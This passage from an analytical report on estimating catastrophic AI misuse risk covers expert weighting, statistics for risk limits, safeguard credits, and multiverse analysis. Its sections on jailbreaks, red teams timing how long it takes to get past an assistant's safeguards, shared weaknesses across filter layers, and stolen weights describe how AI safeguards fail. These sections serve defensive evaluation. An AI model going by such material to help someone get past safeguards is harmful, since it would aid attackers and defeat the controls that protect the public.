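Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert scores well on statistical accuracy if about 90% of the true values fall inside their ranges, and well on informativeness if the ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight.

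In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on their combined measure of accuracy and informativeness. But the gain came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted panels had lower statistical accuracy than the equally weighted ones on the questions kept for checking.

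Robert Clemen had been more sceptical in 2008. He tested performance weights by leaving out one calibration question at a time, and they did better in only nine of 14 studies, a result that chance could easily explain. Cooke objected that this kind of test is biased against his method.

Good calibration questions for catastrophic AI risk are hard to find, but the laboratory trial could provide some. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who had predicted its results most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the top fifth as the cutoff was arbitrary. Predicting how many students can grow cells is also quite different from predicting how many people will try to start an epidemic, so it isn't obvious that these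 15 deserve more weight when estimating the risk of an outbreak.

### Froolow's version of Carlsmith's model

The choice of average also matters when an analyst combines uncertain steps. In October 2022, Froolow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, reworked Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI takeover in the essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*. Froolow replaced the single probability for each premise with a range of people's estimates and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each premise. Most runs gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. Froolow summarised the runs with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave a headline result of about 1.6%. Carlsmith's own estimate by then was more than 10%.

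A simpler example shows why the summary matters so much. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three premises to be true, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three vary independently, there are eight equally likely combinations:

- one gives a risk of 0.1%
- three give 0.9%
- three give 8.1%
- one gives 72.9%

The arithmetic mean is 12.5%, the median is 4.5% and the geometric mean is 2.7%. The headline risk from the same simulation could therefore be one in eight or one in 37, depending on the average used.

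Froolow argued more broadly that people should look at the whole distribution, and that research into whether the risk is high or low would be very valuable. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of a catastrophe. If someone thinks a coin is equally likely to always land heads or never land heads, they should give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. Similarly, someone who is unsure which of the eight combinations is true should put the overall risk at 12.5%.

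Froolow's title refers to a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which used similar simulations to study why humanity hasn't found alien civilisations. They wanted to know how likely it is that there are none nearby, which can't be worked out from the average number of civilisations. In Froolow's model, the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of a catastrophe, so its average gives the overall probability.

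The geometric mean is also the same whether or not the premises vary together. If the probabilities of the three premises in the example were either all 10% or all 90%, the risk would be either 0.1% or 72.9%, with a mean of 36.5%. The geometric mean would still be 2.7%.

### Which statistic a limit should use

A numeric limit has to specify a statistic as well as a number. The table compares Righetti's results for the AI case with his reviewers'. The medians and 95th percentiles are Righetti's published figures. The means are approximations that assume lognormal distributions with those medians and 90% ranges of the same width.

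| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 1.05% | 2.6% | 12.75% |
| His eleven reviewers | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

With a limit of 2% a year, Righetti's and his reviewers' median estimates are both within the limit, and their 95th percentiles both exceed it. Righetti's mean also exceeds the limit, but his reviewers' mean does not. Changing the panel changes the median by a factor of less than two, while using the 95th percentile instead of the median multiplies Righetti's estimate by 12.

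The median is easy to explain and changes little when someone revises the extreme values. But an estimate of 1% that could easily be 13% has the same median as one that is almost certainly close to 1%, and a regulator would want to treat the two differently.

The mean is the right choice if the limit is on the probability of a catastrophe, as the coin example shows. American nuclear regulators also compare mean estimates with their guidelines. But the mean depends on the upper end of the distribution, where experts have the least evidence. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the humans' mean was above the middle half of their results, so it depended mostly on values they considered unlikely.

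A limit on the 95th percentile of the risk estimate gives the developer a reason to pay for research, since better evidence usually narrows the range. It also makes approval harder for a harmless model that nobody has studied much. And it rewards overconfidence, because experts who give narrow ranges will produce a low 95th percentile even if they know no more than anyone else.

The way the organisers combine the ranges can have the same effect. The reviewers' 3.3% is the median of eleven 95th percentiles, so it describes a typical reviewer's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between reviewers. Suppose ten of the eleven had put their 95th percentile at 3.3% and the last was sure the risk was at least 20%. The published figure would still be 3.3%, but a pool that weighted the reviewers equally would put about 9% of the probability at 20% or above, so its 95th percentile would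 be at least 20%.

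## Crediting safeguards

Righetti's estimate describes an AI system without safeguards, but companies that sell access to a capable model rarely offer it that way. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters over what users ask and what the model answers, and ban suspicious accounts. An analyst who wants to know the risk from the product as sold has to decide what fraction of the added risk these measures remove. This fraction is the safeguard credit:

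Remaining risk = baseline + (1 − credit) × added risk

With Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year and added risk of 0.90 points, the formula gives these results:

| Credit | Remaining added risk | Total risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 points | 1.05% |
| 50% | 0.45 points | 0.60% |
| 90% | 0.09 points | 0.24% |
| 99% | 0.009 points | 0.16% |
| 99.9% | 0.0009 points | 0.15% |

A 99% credit for safeguards divides the added risk by 100. This is a larger effect than in the earlier examples, where using the 95th percentile instead of the median multiplied Righetti's estimate by 12, and replacing the no-AI baseline with rivals' current models divided the added risk by 18. An analyst could therefore make cautious choices about everything else and still get a very low estimate. Even if the risk with AI were 12.75% a year, a 99% credit would leave only 0.13 percentage points of added risk.

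The total can't fall below the baseline, because a developer's filters don't affect attackers who never use its model. If a developer applied a 90% credit to the whole 1.05%, it would get 0.105%, which is less than the risk without any AI. A reviewer can catch this mistake by comparing the final figure with the baseline.

An analyst can also start from the limit and calculate the credit a developer needs. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that any two of the following determine the third: the risk a company accepts, what its model can do and how well its protections must work. If the limit is 0.1 points of added risk and the unprotected model adds 0.9, the credit must be at least 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 89%. If the unprotected model adds 5 points, the credit must be at least 98%. Both the limit and the required credit are best set before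 the developer tests its safeguards. Campos and colleagues think that developers have few protections against the gravest risks, so developers may have to restrict their models' capabilities instead.

### Fewer able attackers

A single factor is easy to apply, but it doesn't show how the safeguard is supposed to work. A modeller can instead reduce the number of people whom AI enables to carry out an attack. In the hand calculation for Righetti's scenario, AI raised the risk from 0.17% to 1.4% a year. If safeguards deny help to 90% of the people in that calculation, AI raises the share of science graduates who could succeed in the laboratory from 1% to 2%, instead of to 11%, and helps the other two groups a tenth as much as before.

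The result now depends on what people believe about the safeguards. If the two less expert groups still try twice as often, as Righetti assumed, the risk is 0.34% a year, a credit of 86%. If they have heard that the safeguards work and try no more often than before AI, the risk is 0.24%, a credit of 95%. The filters leave 2.6 times as much added risk in the first case as in the second, and testing them can't show which case is right.

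A safeguard can also make an attack slower or more expensive without stopping anyone. To credit that effect, an analyst needs to know how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

### The experts' 89%

In their biorisk survey, Williams and colleagues asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% in that case, compared with 0.3% in general. The experts then considered a world in which AI companies take measures against jailbreaks and the law requires sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%, so the implied credit is

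(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

This is a forecast about imagined measures, and no test has confirmed it. It also combines three separate medians, so it may not match the credit any one expert would have given.

No single developer could deliver the whole package. Only governments can make screening compulsory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI side of the package also required frontier models to be proprietary, with no published weights. A developer can keep its own weights private but can't stop its rivals from publishing theirs.

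A developer's own share of the 89% could be large or small. If safeguards on AI models stop 70% of the added risk and screening stops 65% of the rest, together they stop 1 − 0.3 × 0.35, or about 89%. The risk without the screening law would then be 0.59% a year. Safeguards that stop 30% and screening that stops 85% of the rest also stop about 89% together, but the risk without the law would be 0.97% a year. With a limit of 0.8%, the developer's own measures would be enough only under the first split.

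Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, and the credit formula leaves out this effect. If screening halved the baseline to 0.15%, AI would account for 0.25 percentage points of the remaining 0.4%, and the credit on the added risk would be 74%.

A developer can reasonably count a law already in force that requires DNA companies to screen orders, since the law will stop some people who misuse the developer's model. But the law should be included in both the baseline and the AI case, and every developer's estimate should reflect it equally. Otherwise each developer could present the same law as its own safeguard. If the data behind the estimate come from a period when DNA companies already screened some orders, the estimate should count only the additional screening.

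A risk estimate should not give credit for a law that is still a proposal. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends compulsory screening of all orders for DNA longer than 50 nucleotides (its basic units), with customer verification and mandatory reports when a customer fails the checks. This recommendation lowers the risk only once governments adopt and enforce it. A reviewer could ask for two estimates, one that counts only the developer's own measures and one that also counts the laws in force.

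### SaferAI's credit of zero

SaferAI's nine cyber models include no risk reduction from safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. They reason that even frontier models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks in 2025, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities. They also leave out any improvement in defences, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

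Murray and colleagues point out that they could include safeguards by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If safeguards change only access, the credit they deserve is 1 minus this probability. Attackers would probably differ in how often they get access. If a state's hackers got it 95% of the time and hobbyists 20% of the time, the same safeguards would deserve a credit of 5% in an espionage scenario and 80% in a phishing scenario. Using the same credit for all nine scenarios would be wrong for most of them.

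Giving safeguards zero credit is sensible for an open-weight model, since users can remove them. For a closed model it is cautious, but a developer that has worked for years to improve its filters gets the same estimate as one that switches them off. Like a capability score, the estimate then does not reflect how well the safeguards work.

### From red-team hours to a risk figure

A developer could instead try to measure the credit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this with a red team, a group of people who try to break a system's defences. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and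 less than $30,000 to spend.

The developer gets from the red team's results to a risk estimate in six steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Each red-team member tries to get answers from the protected assistant, taking the requests in any order. Graders score an answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. This produces a curve for each member that relates time spent to requests fulfilled.
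3. The developer adds time for account bans. It lets members carry on when they would have lost their accounts, while a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
4. The developer combines the curves and extends them into a trend, E(r), which is the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. Experts estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year, how much damage a success causes and how long novices will keep trying. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, both with no assistant and with an unprotected one.
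6. The developer adds the delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with the unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

The expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all novices. The assistant's added risk is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The published formula for R with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake. Anyone who used it as printed would find that no protected assistant ever adds risk.)

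Suppose there is one attempt a year, and half of novices give up after three months and the other half after twelve. The table shows their chances of success, using made-up numbers.

| | Give up after 3 months | Give up after 12 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Safeguards that cost nine months | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
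| Safeguards that cost one month | 0.6% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

With the stronger safeguards, a novice needs twelve months to make the progress that would otherwise take three. Novices who give up after three months do no better than they would without the assistant. The added risk falls from 2.7 points to 0.25, which is a credit of 91%. If somebody then shares a workaround that cuts the delay to one month, the credit falls to about 15%, although the developer hasn't changed anything.

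Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this calculation. They concede that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so any error should overstate the risk.

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
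- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The fixed number of attempts would be hard to set conservatively, because today's number leaves out people who would try only if success became more likely. The assumption about requests could also make the safeguards look too strong. A novice who finds that every answer takes days of effort might ask only the most valuable questions and look up the rest elsewhere. But red-team members can pick the easiest requests first, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they would be for a novice who needs particular answers.

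Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working for as long as the assistant is in use, because safeguards can weaken after release, when far more people start looking for flaws. They also simulated the sudden appearance of a workaround that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. A developer that always responds within one month, if necessary by restricting access, would keep the risk below the limit.

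The three months come from example settings, and the simulation assumes that news of the workaround attracts no additional attackers. The delay would also be much shorter for an attack that takes days to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say a month would then be too slow, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more useful than no model. Its main advantage over a bare credit of 90% is that critics can dispute the delay, the number of attempts or novices' patience separately.

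In this calculation, the developer's own safeguards lengthen the delay, while measures outside its control, such as better public defences, would lower the damage per success or the chance of success. An analyst who separates them this way can't easily attribute the effect of a DNA-screening law to the developer's filters.

### Layers that fail together

Developers generally use several layers of defence, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If there are three layers and each stops 90% of attackers, it is tempting to multiply the failure rates:

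0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

This would justify a credit of 99.9%, but only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that 5% of the time a shared weakness defeats all three at once, and that they are independent the rest of the time. The share of attackers who get through is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

The credit falls to about 95%, and the remaining added risk is 51 times the figure from simple multiplication. In Righetti's scenario, that risk would be 0.046 points a year instead of 0.0009.

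| Defences | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared weakness | 0.1% |
| Three layers, shared weakness 5% of the time | 5.1% |
| Four layers, shared weakness 5% of the time | 5.0% |
| Three layers, shared weakness 1% of the time | 1.1% |

Adding a fourth layer barely reduces the risk while the shared weakness remains, but making that weakness rarer reduces the risk almost in proportion. A developer that multiplies the layers' failure rates together will misjudge where to spend its money, because in its calculation every additional layer cuts the risk tenfold.

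Layers that resemble one another are likely to share weaknesses. A model's refusals and the filters around it may all rely on similar training examples, so a harmful request that gets past one may get past all of them. Account bans may depend on the same filters to flag suspicious users, in which case a request that gets past the filters won't trigger a ban either. Layers of different kinds, such as a filter and a check of the customer's identity, probably share fewer weaknesses. If developers design each layer to catch what the others miss, the layers together could even stop more harmful requests than they would if they failed independently.

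A developer has to test the layers together to measure how much they depend on each other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts get past one filter, and that a second filter stops 90% of all attempts. If the two filters were independent, about 10 of those 100 would also get past the second. If 60 do, the second filter stops only 40% of the attempts that the first one missed. A reviewer should therefore ask how each layer performs against attempts that have already got past the others.

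The supporting claims in a safety case raise a similar problem. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often assume they are independent. The case by Clymer and colleagues rests on about ten claims, for instance that the requests are representative and that the red team is more skilled than real novices. If ten claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 60%. One false claim wouldn't necessarily put the risk above the limit, since the developer is supposed to choose cautious values throughout. But several claims rest on expert judgement, and if the same experts make most of those judgements, a single blind spot could undermine more than one claim.

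### What test results leave out

Safety reports can describe a safeguard's strength in several ways, most of which don't give a credit directly. Clymer and colleagues cite joint tests by the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024, which indicated that models at the time were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. That finding supports a low credit but not a particular number. If a report gives the hours that experts needed to get past the safeguards, an analyst still has to estimate how many attackers would keep trying for that long.

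The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks is especially easy to mistake for the share of risk it removes. The two differ because an attacker who fails can try again. If a filter blocks 99% of requests and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer bans the attacker after five tries, the chance falls to about 5%. A sustained attack may need many useful answers, which would make it harder than this calculation suggests.

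Counting people instead of requests gives a figure closer to a credit, but it requires a large test. If 100 red-team members all fail, the true success rate among people like them could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level, so the test supports a credit of about 97%. A credit of 99% would require about 300 people, all failing, and 99.9% would require about 3,000. The result applies only to attackers no more skilled, patient or well connected than the red team. A reviewer should also check what the red team stood to gain. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying its members well for breaking the safeguards and making sure that none of them owns shares in the company.

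Somebody could also steal the model's weights and run it without any safeguards. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that thieves take the weights and release them publicly. On average, at least 2% of the added risk then remains, so the credit can't exceed 98%, however good the filters are. If the thief were a government that kept the weights to itself, lone attackers would gain nothing, but the credit in a scenario about that government would fall. The only evidence on this point in the example safety case is a sentence stating that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A developer that claims a credit of 99% would need to provide much more evidence.

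Safeguards also change after the test. A developer might relax a filter because it blocks too many legitimate biologists, or add a feature that the filter doesn't cover. If a credit of 99% holds for eleven months and falls to 50% for one month, the average over the year is about 95%, and the remaining added risk is five times as high as the test indicated. When a safeguard changes, it should therefore receive no credit until the developer has repeated the test.

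Finally, attackers whom the safeguards stop may switch to an open-weight model. In the earlier comparison of baselines, the risk was 0.60% a year with the best open-weight model available and 1.05% with the new one. Perfect safeguards on the new model could therefore lower the risk only to 0.60%. That removes half of the 0.90 percentage points that AI adds to the no-AI baseline, so a developer using that baseline can claim at most a 50% credit. If it claimed 99%, it would report a total risk of 0.16% a year when the public faced at least 0.60%.

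## Computing the estimate under every defensible combination of choices

A developer that claims a 99% safeguard credit may have been cautious everywhere else, or it may have chosen the lowest defensible option at every step. A reader who sees only the final estimate can't tell which. One remedy is to calculate the estimate under every defensible combination of choices and publish all the results. Social scientists developed two versions of this method, multiverse analysis and the specification curve, because many published findings turned out to depend on arbitrary decisions about the data.

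### Two reanalyses of published findings

Multiverse analysis dates from 2016, when a group of psychologists and statisticians reanalysed a study of 275 women. The study had reported that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Its p-value was 0.012, so a difference at least this large would appear about 1.2% of the time if there were no effect.

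To get this result, the original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to predict the next period, whether a woman who is dating one person counts as single, and whom to exclude for irregular cycles or uncertain dates. The reanalysis listed two to five reasonable options for each decision, mostly taken from the same researchers' other papers. These made 180 combinations, but 60 were inconsistent, for example because they used a woman's own report of her cycle length for one purpose and a calculated length for another. Only seven of the remaining 120 gave a statistically significant result.

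Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, applied a similar idea to the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to test it, which differed in the storms included, the measure of femininity, the other variables and the statistical model. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most of the estimates were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant.

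A specification curve plots such estimates from lowest to highest. Marks under each point show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether one option accounts for most of the low or high results. In the hurricane example, a negative estimate required an unusual combination of options. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, multiverse analysis usually displays results as a histogram and a grid of coloured tiles.

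Simonsohn and colleagues also test the whole curve for significance. They shuffle the hurricanes' names at random, recalculate all 1,728 estimates, and repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces a curve like the real one. This step can't be applied to catastrophic AI risk, because there is no data set of catastrophes to shuffle. The rest of the method works for any calculation that depends on choices.

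### The procedure for a risk estimate

Applied to a risk estimate, the method has five steps:

1. List every choice in the estimate and the defensible options for each.
2. Remove options that are mistaken or that nearly repeat another option, and combinations that contradict themselves. A 90% credit for filters makes no sense for an open-weight model, for example.
3. Calculate the estimate for every remaining combination. If there are too many, a random sample of a few thousand will do.
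4. Plot the results in order of size, with the options marked underneath and the limit drawn as a line.
5. Find out which choices account for most of the spread by changing each one while holding the others fixed.

Many risk analysts already use a simpler method, varying one input at a time from a preferred specification. This shows how sensitive the estimate is to each input, but not what happens when several choices shift the estimate in the same direction. It can also miss cases where one choice matters more after another has changed.

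A multiverse analysis also differs from a Monte Carlo simulation. Righetti's simulation draws values for uncertain quantities, such as the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, but runs every draw through the same model. Total risk and added risk are different quantities that answer different questions, so the simulation can't choose between them by random draw. An analyst can combine the methods by running a simulation within each specification, which gives each point on the curve its own range.

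### Seventy-two versions of one estimate

Righetti's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers is small enough to show the whole procedure. The following numbers illustrate the method and are not an estimate of the risk from any AI system. They use the point values from the hand calculation and vary five choices:

- **The people counted.** An analyst might count all three of Righetti's groups, or only biology PhDs and science graduates if other people seem unlikely to succeed.
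- **Attempts.** AI help either doubles the rate of attempts outside the PhD group, as Righetti assumes, or leaves it unchanged.
- **Epidemics.** The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is 10%, 20% or 40%, which are the low end, centre and high end of Righetti's range.
- **The measure.** The result is either total risk or the risk added to the baseline without AI.
- **Safeguard credit.** Safeguards remove 0%, 50% or 90% of the added risk.

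That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 specifications. In all of them, the mislabelled parameter O is the share of attackers who get past real-world obstacles. The list excludes the other reading of O because it is mistaken. Including it would raise the highest result to about 4.8%.

The table gives the annual probability of an epidemic, in per cent. The figures have three decimal places so that readers can check them against a limit, although the inputs are far less precise.

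| Groups | Attempts with AI | Chance of epidemic | Total, credit 0 | Total, 50% | Total, 90% | Added, credit 0 | Added, 50% | Added, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Doubled | 10% | 0.688 | 0.387 | 0.147 | 0.602 | 0.301 | 0.060 |
| Three | Doubled | 20% | 1.376 | 0.775 | 0.294 | 1.203 | 0.602 | 0.120 |
| Three | Doubled | 40% | 2.753 | 1.550 | 0.587 | 2.406 | 1.203 | 0.241 |
| Three | Unchanged | 10% | 0.404 | 0.246 | 0.118 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
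| Three | Unchanged | 20% | 0.809 | 0.491 | 0.237 | 0.635 | 0.318 | 0.064 |
| Three | Unchanged | 40% | 1.618 | 0.982 | 0.474 | 1.271 | 0.635 | 0.127 |
| Two | Doubled | 10% | 0.556 | 0.318 | 0.128 | 0.476 | 0.238 | 0.048 |
| Two | Doubled | 20% | 1.112 | 0.636 | 0.255 | 0.952 | 0.476 | 0.095 |
| Two | Doubled | 40% | 2.225 | 1.273 | 0.511 | 1.904 | 0.952 | 0.190 |
| Two | Unchanged | 10% | 0.338 | 0.209 | 0.106 | 0.258 | 0.129 | 0.026 |
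| Two | Unchanged | 20% | 0.677 | 0.419 | 0.212 | 0.517 | 0.258 | 0.052 |
| Two | Unchanged | 40% | 1.354 | 0.837 | 0.424 | 1.033 | 0.517 | 0.103 |

The highest result is about 2.75%, based on 0.0688 attacks a year and a 40% chance that each causes an epidemic. The lowest is about 0.026%, based on 0.0258 added attacks a year, safeguards that stop 90% of them, and a 10% chance that each remaining attack causes an epidemic. The highest is about 107 times the lowest, although every specification describes the same hypothetical AI system and uses the same estimates of who could succeed in the laboratory.

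Of the 72 specifications, 58 pass with a limit of 1% a year, 40 with a limit of 0.5%, and seven with a limit of 0.1%. The median result is about 0.45%, and the middle half of results run from about 0.21% to 0.82%. A developer with a limit of 0.5% could therefore choose among 40 specifications that pass, and a critic could choose among 32 that fail.

### Which choices matter most

The next table shows how much each choice changes the result with the other four held fixed, and how many specifications pass a limit of 0.5% under each option.

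| Choice | Largest result divided by smallest | Specifications under 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard credit of 0, 50% or 90% | 3.2 to 10 | 5, 13 and 22 of 24 |
| Chance of an epidemic of 10%, 20% or 40% | 4 | 21, 13 and 6 of 24 |
| Total or added risk | 1.1 to 4.1 | 18 and 22 of 36 |
| Attempts doubled or unchanged | 1.2 to 1.9 | 16 and 24 of 36 |
| Three groups or two | 1.1 to 1.3 | 19 and 21 of 36 |

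The credit given to safeguards affects the estimate most, followed by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. On a specification curve, 15 of the 18 lowest estimates would use a 90% credit, and none of the 18 highest would. Leaving out 200 million people hardly changes the estimate, because the model assigns them very low probabilities of trying and of succeeding.

How much the choice between total and added risk changes the estimate depends heavily on the credit given to safeguards. Without safeguards, total risk is 1.1 to 1.3 times the added risk, since AI causes most of it. With a 90% credit, total risk is 2.4 to 4.1 times the added risk, because safeguards reduce the added risk but not the baseline.

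An analyst who varied one input at a time would have missed the lowest estimates. Righetti's own choices give 1.38%. The single change that lowers this most, applying a 90% credit, gives 0.29%, but 26 of the 72 specifications give lower estimates. The analyst would also see little effect from switching from total to added risk, which by itself lowers the estimate only from 1.38% to 1.20%.

Simonsohn and colleagues want their method to reduce the influence of arbitrary decisions, not of real disagreements about what to measure. By that standard, total and added risk shouldn't be plotted on the same curve once a regulator has said which one the limit covers. If the limit is on total risk, the 36 remaining specifications give estimates from 0.106% to 2.75%, a factor of 26, and all exceed a limit of 0.1%. If the limit is on added risk, the estimates still differ by a factor of 93.

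### Twenty-nine teams and one set of football data

In the example, one analyst imagined what others might have chosen. Researchers have also given the same problem to several independent teams and compared their answers. These teams had no limit to meet, so their results show how much competent people's answers differ without that incentive.

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known case, in which 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team received the same data on 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the 3,147 referees they had encountered in their careers. The teams submitted their analyses, commented on one another's methods and could then revise their own.

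The teams reported their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs about referees readily explained the differences in their results. Peer ratings of the quality of each analysis didn't explain them either, so a regulator couldn't have found the right answer by picking the highest-rated analysis.

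*Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2021) reanalysed the project after many readers had drawn sweeping conclusions from it about social science. Some of the spread in the teams' results may reflect different readings of the question. A team that compares players within one league and position is answering a narrower question than a team that compares all players, and both could be right. The same problem arises when two companies report a "catastrophic risk" and only one includes cyberattacks.

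The highest odds ratio was 3.3 times the lowest, a small difference compared with those between AI risk estimates. But the football analysts had records of how often each referee had sent off each player, while analysts of catastrophic risk have no such records. Industrial risk analysis is therefore a closer comparison.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams assessed the risk from the same ammonia store. They included national safety institutes, a consultancy, a university and the British regulator's specialists. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results. The teams visited the site together, received the same documents and shared the answers to their questions. Each team then applied its own methods, first to accidents it had identified and then to a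 common list of eleven that included a burst pipe and a ruptured tank.

Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh counted the independent failures that an accident would require. For some accidents, the highest frequency estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. One reason was that the teams had filled gaps in the instructions differently. For example, some teams analysed 900 metres of one pipe and another analysed 10 metres.

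The organisers then fixed the length of the pipes, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the eleven accidents.

| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a ten-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a four-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 620 |
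| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Common assumptions greatly narrowed the spread of estimates for pipes, where the teams had mostly disagreed about the facts of the plant. They barely narrowed it for the truck's unloading arm. One team had divided the arm's failure into four causes, found data for only one and guessed the other three, and the guesses dominated the result. For the truck's tank, the spread grew twentyfold because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

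Lauridsen and colleagues' own figures show that, in the second round, the highest estimate was still more than 100 times the lowest for four of the eleven accidents. They nevertheless summarise the spread as one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck's unloading arm as the only exception.

The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. One team estimated that if a ship's tank ruptured in unfavourable weather, the ammonia could kill 1% of people as far away as 65 metres, while two others estimated 10,000 metres. Experts didn't yet know how much of the spilled ammonia would dissolve in the water and how much would evaporate.

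For the refrigerated storage tank, the main problem was that teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the tank's whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the surrounding concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed a hole in part of the roof. A phrase such as "the attacker obtains the model's help" is at least as ambiguous.

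The teams that calculated frequencies still largely agreed on which accidents were most likely, and completely agreed on which were least likely. Analysts of AI risk might similarly agree on which scenarios are more dangerous, or which safeguards reduce risk more, even if their absolute estimates differ a hundredfold. Such rankings can guide spending on safeguards, but they can't show whether a model meets a numeric limit.

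All the teams' estimates also exceeded the Dutch limit, which allowed ten deaths in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 years. Their estimates for such an accident ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. Even the lowest was over the limit because the organisers had exaggerated the population around the plant to bring out differences between the teams. Similarly, all 72 versions of Righetti's estimate would fall below a limit of 3% a year and exceed one of 0.02%. The choice of specification affects whether an estimate meets the limit only when the limit lies inside the range of results.

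### Earlier exercises with reactor risk models

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped run the ammonia study, had already organised four exercises on the kind of risk assessment used for nuclear reactors. They covered system reliability, failures with a common cause, human error, and the modelling of whole accident sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). Human behaviour and failures with a common cause also make AI risks hard to model.

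Lauridsen and colleagues mention an early exercise on systems reliability in which the error range that each team gave for its own estimate was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A team's error range covers uncertainty about the inputs to its model, but usually not the chance that another team would have built a different model.

If this result carries over to AI risk, the estimates from several independent teams would spread even further than Righetti's already wide 90% range.

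### Objections to the method

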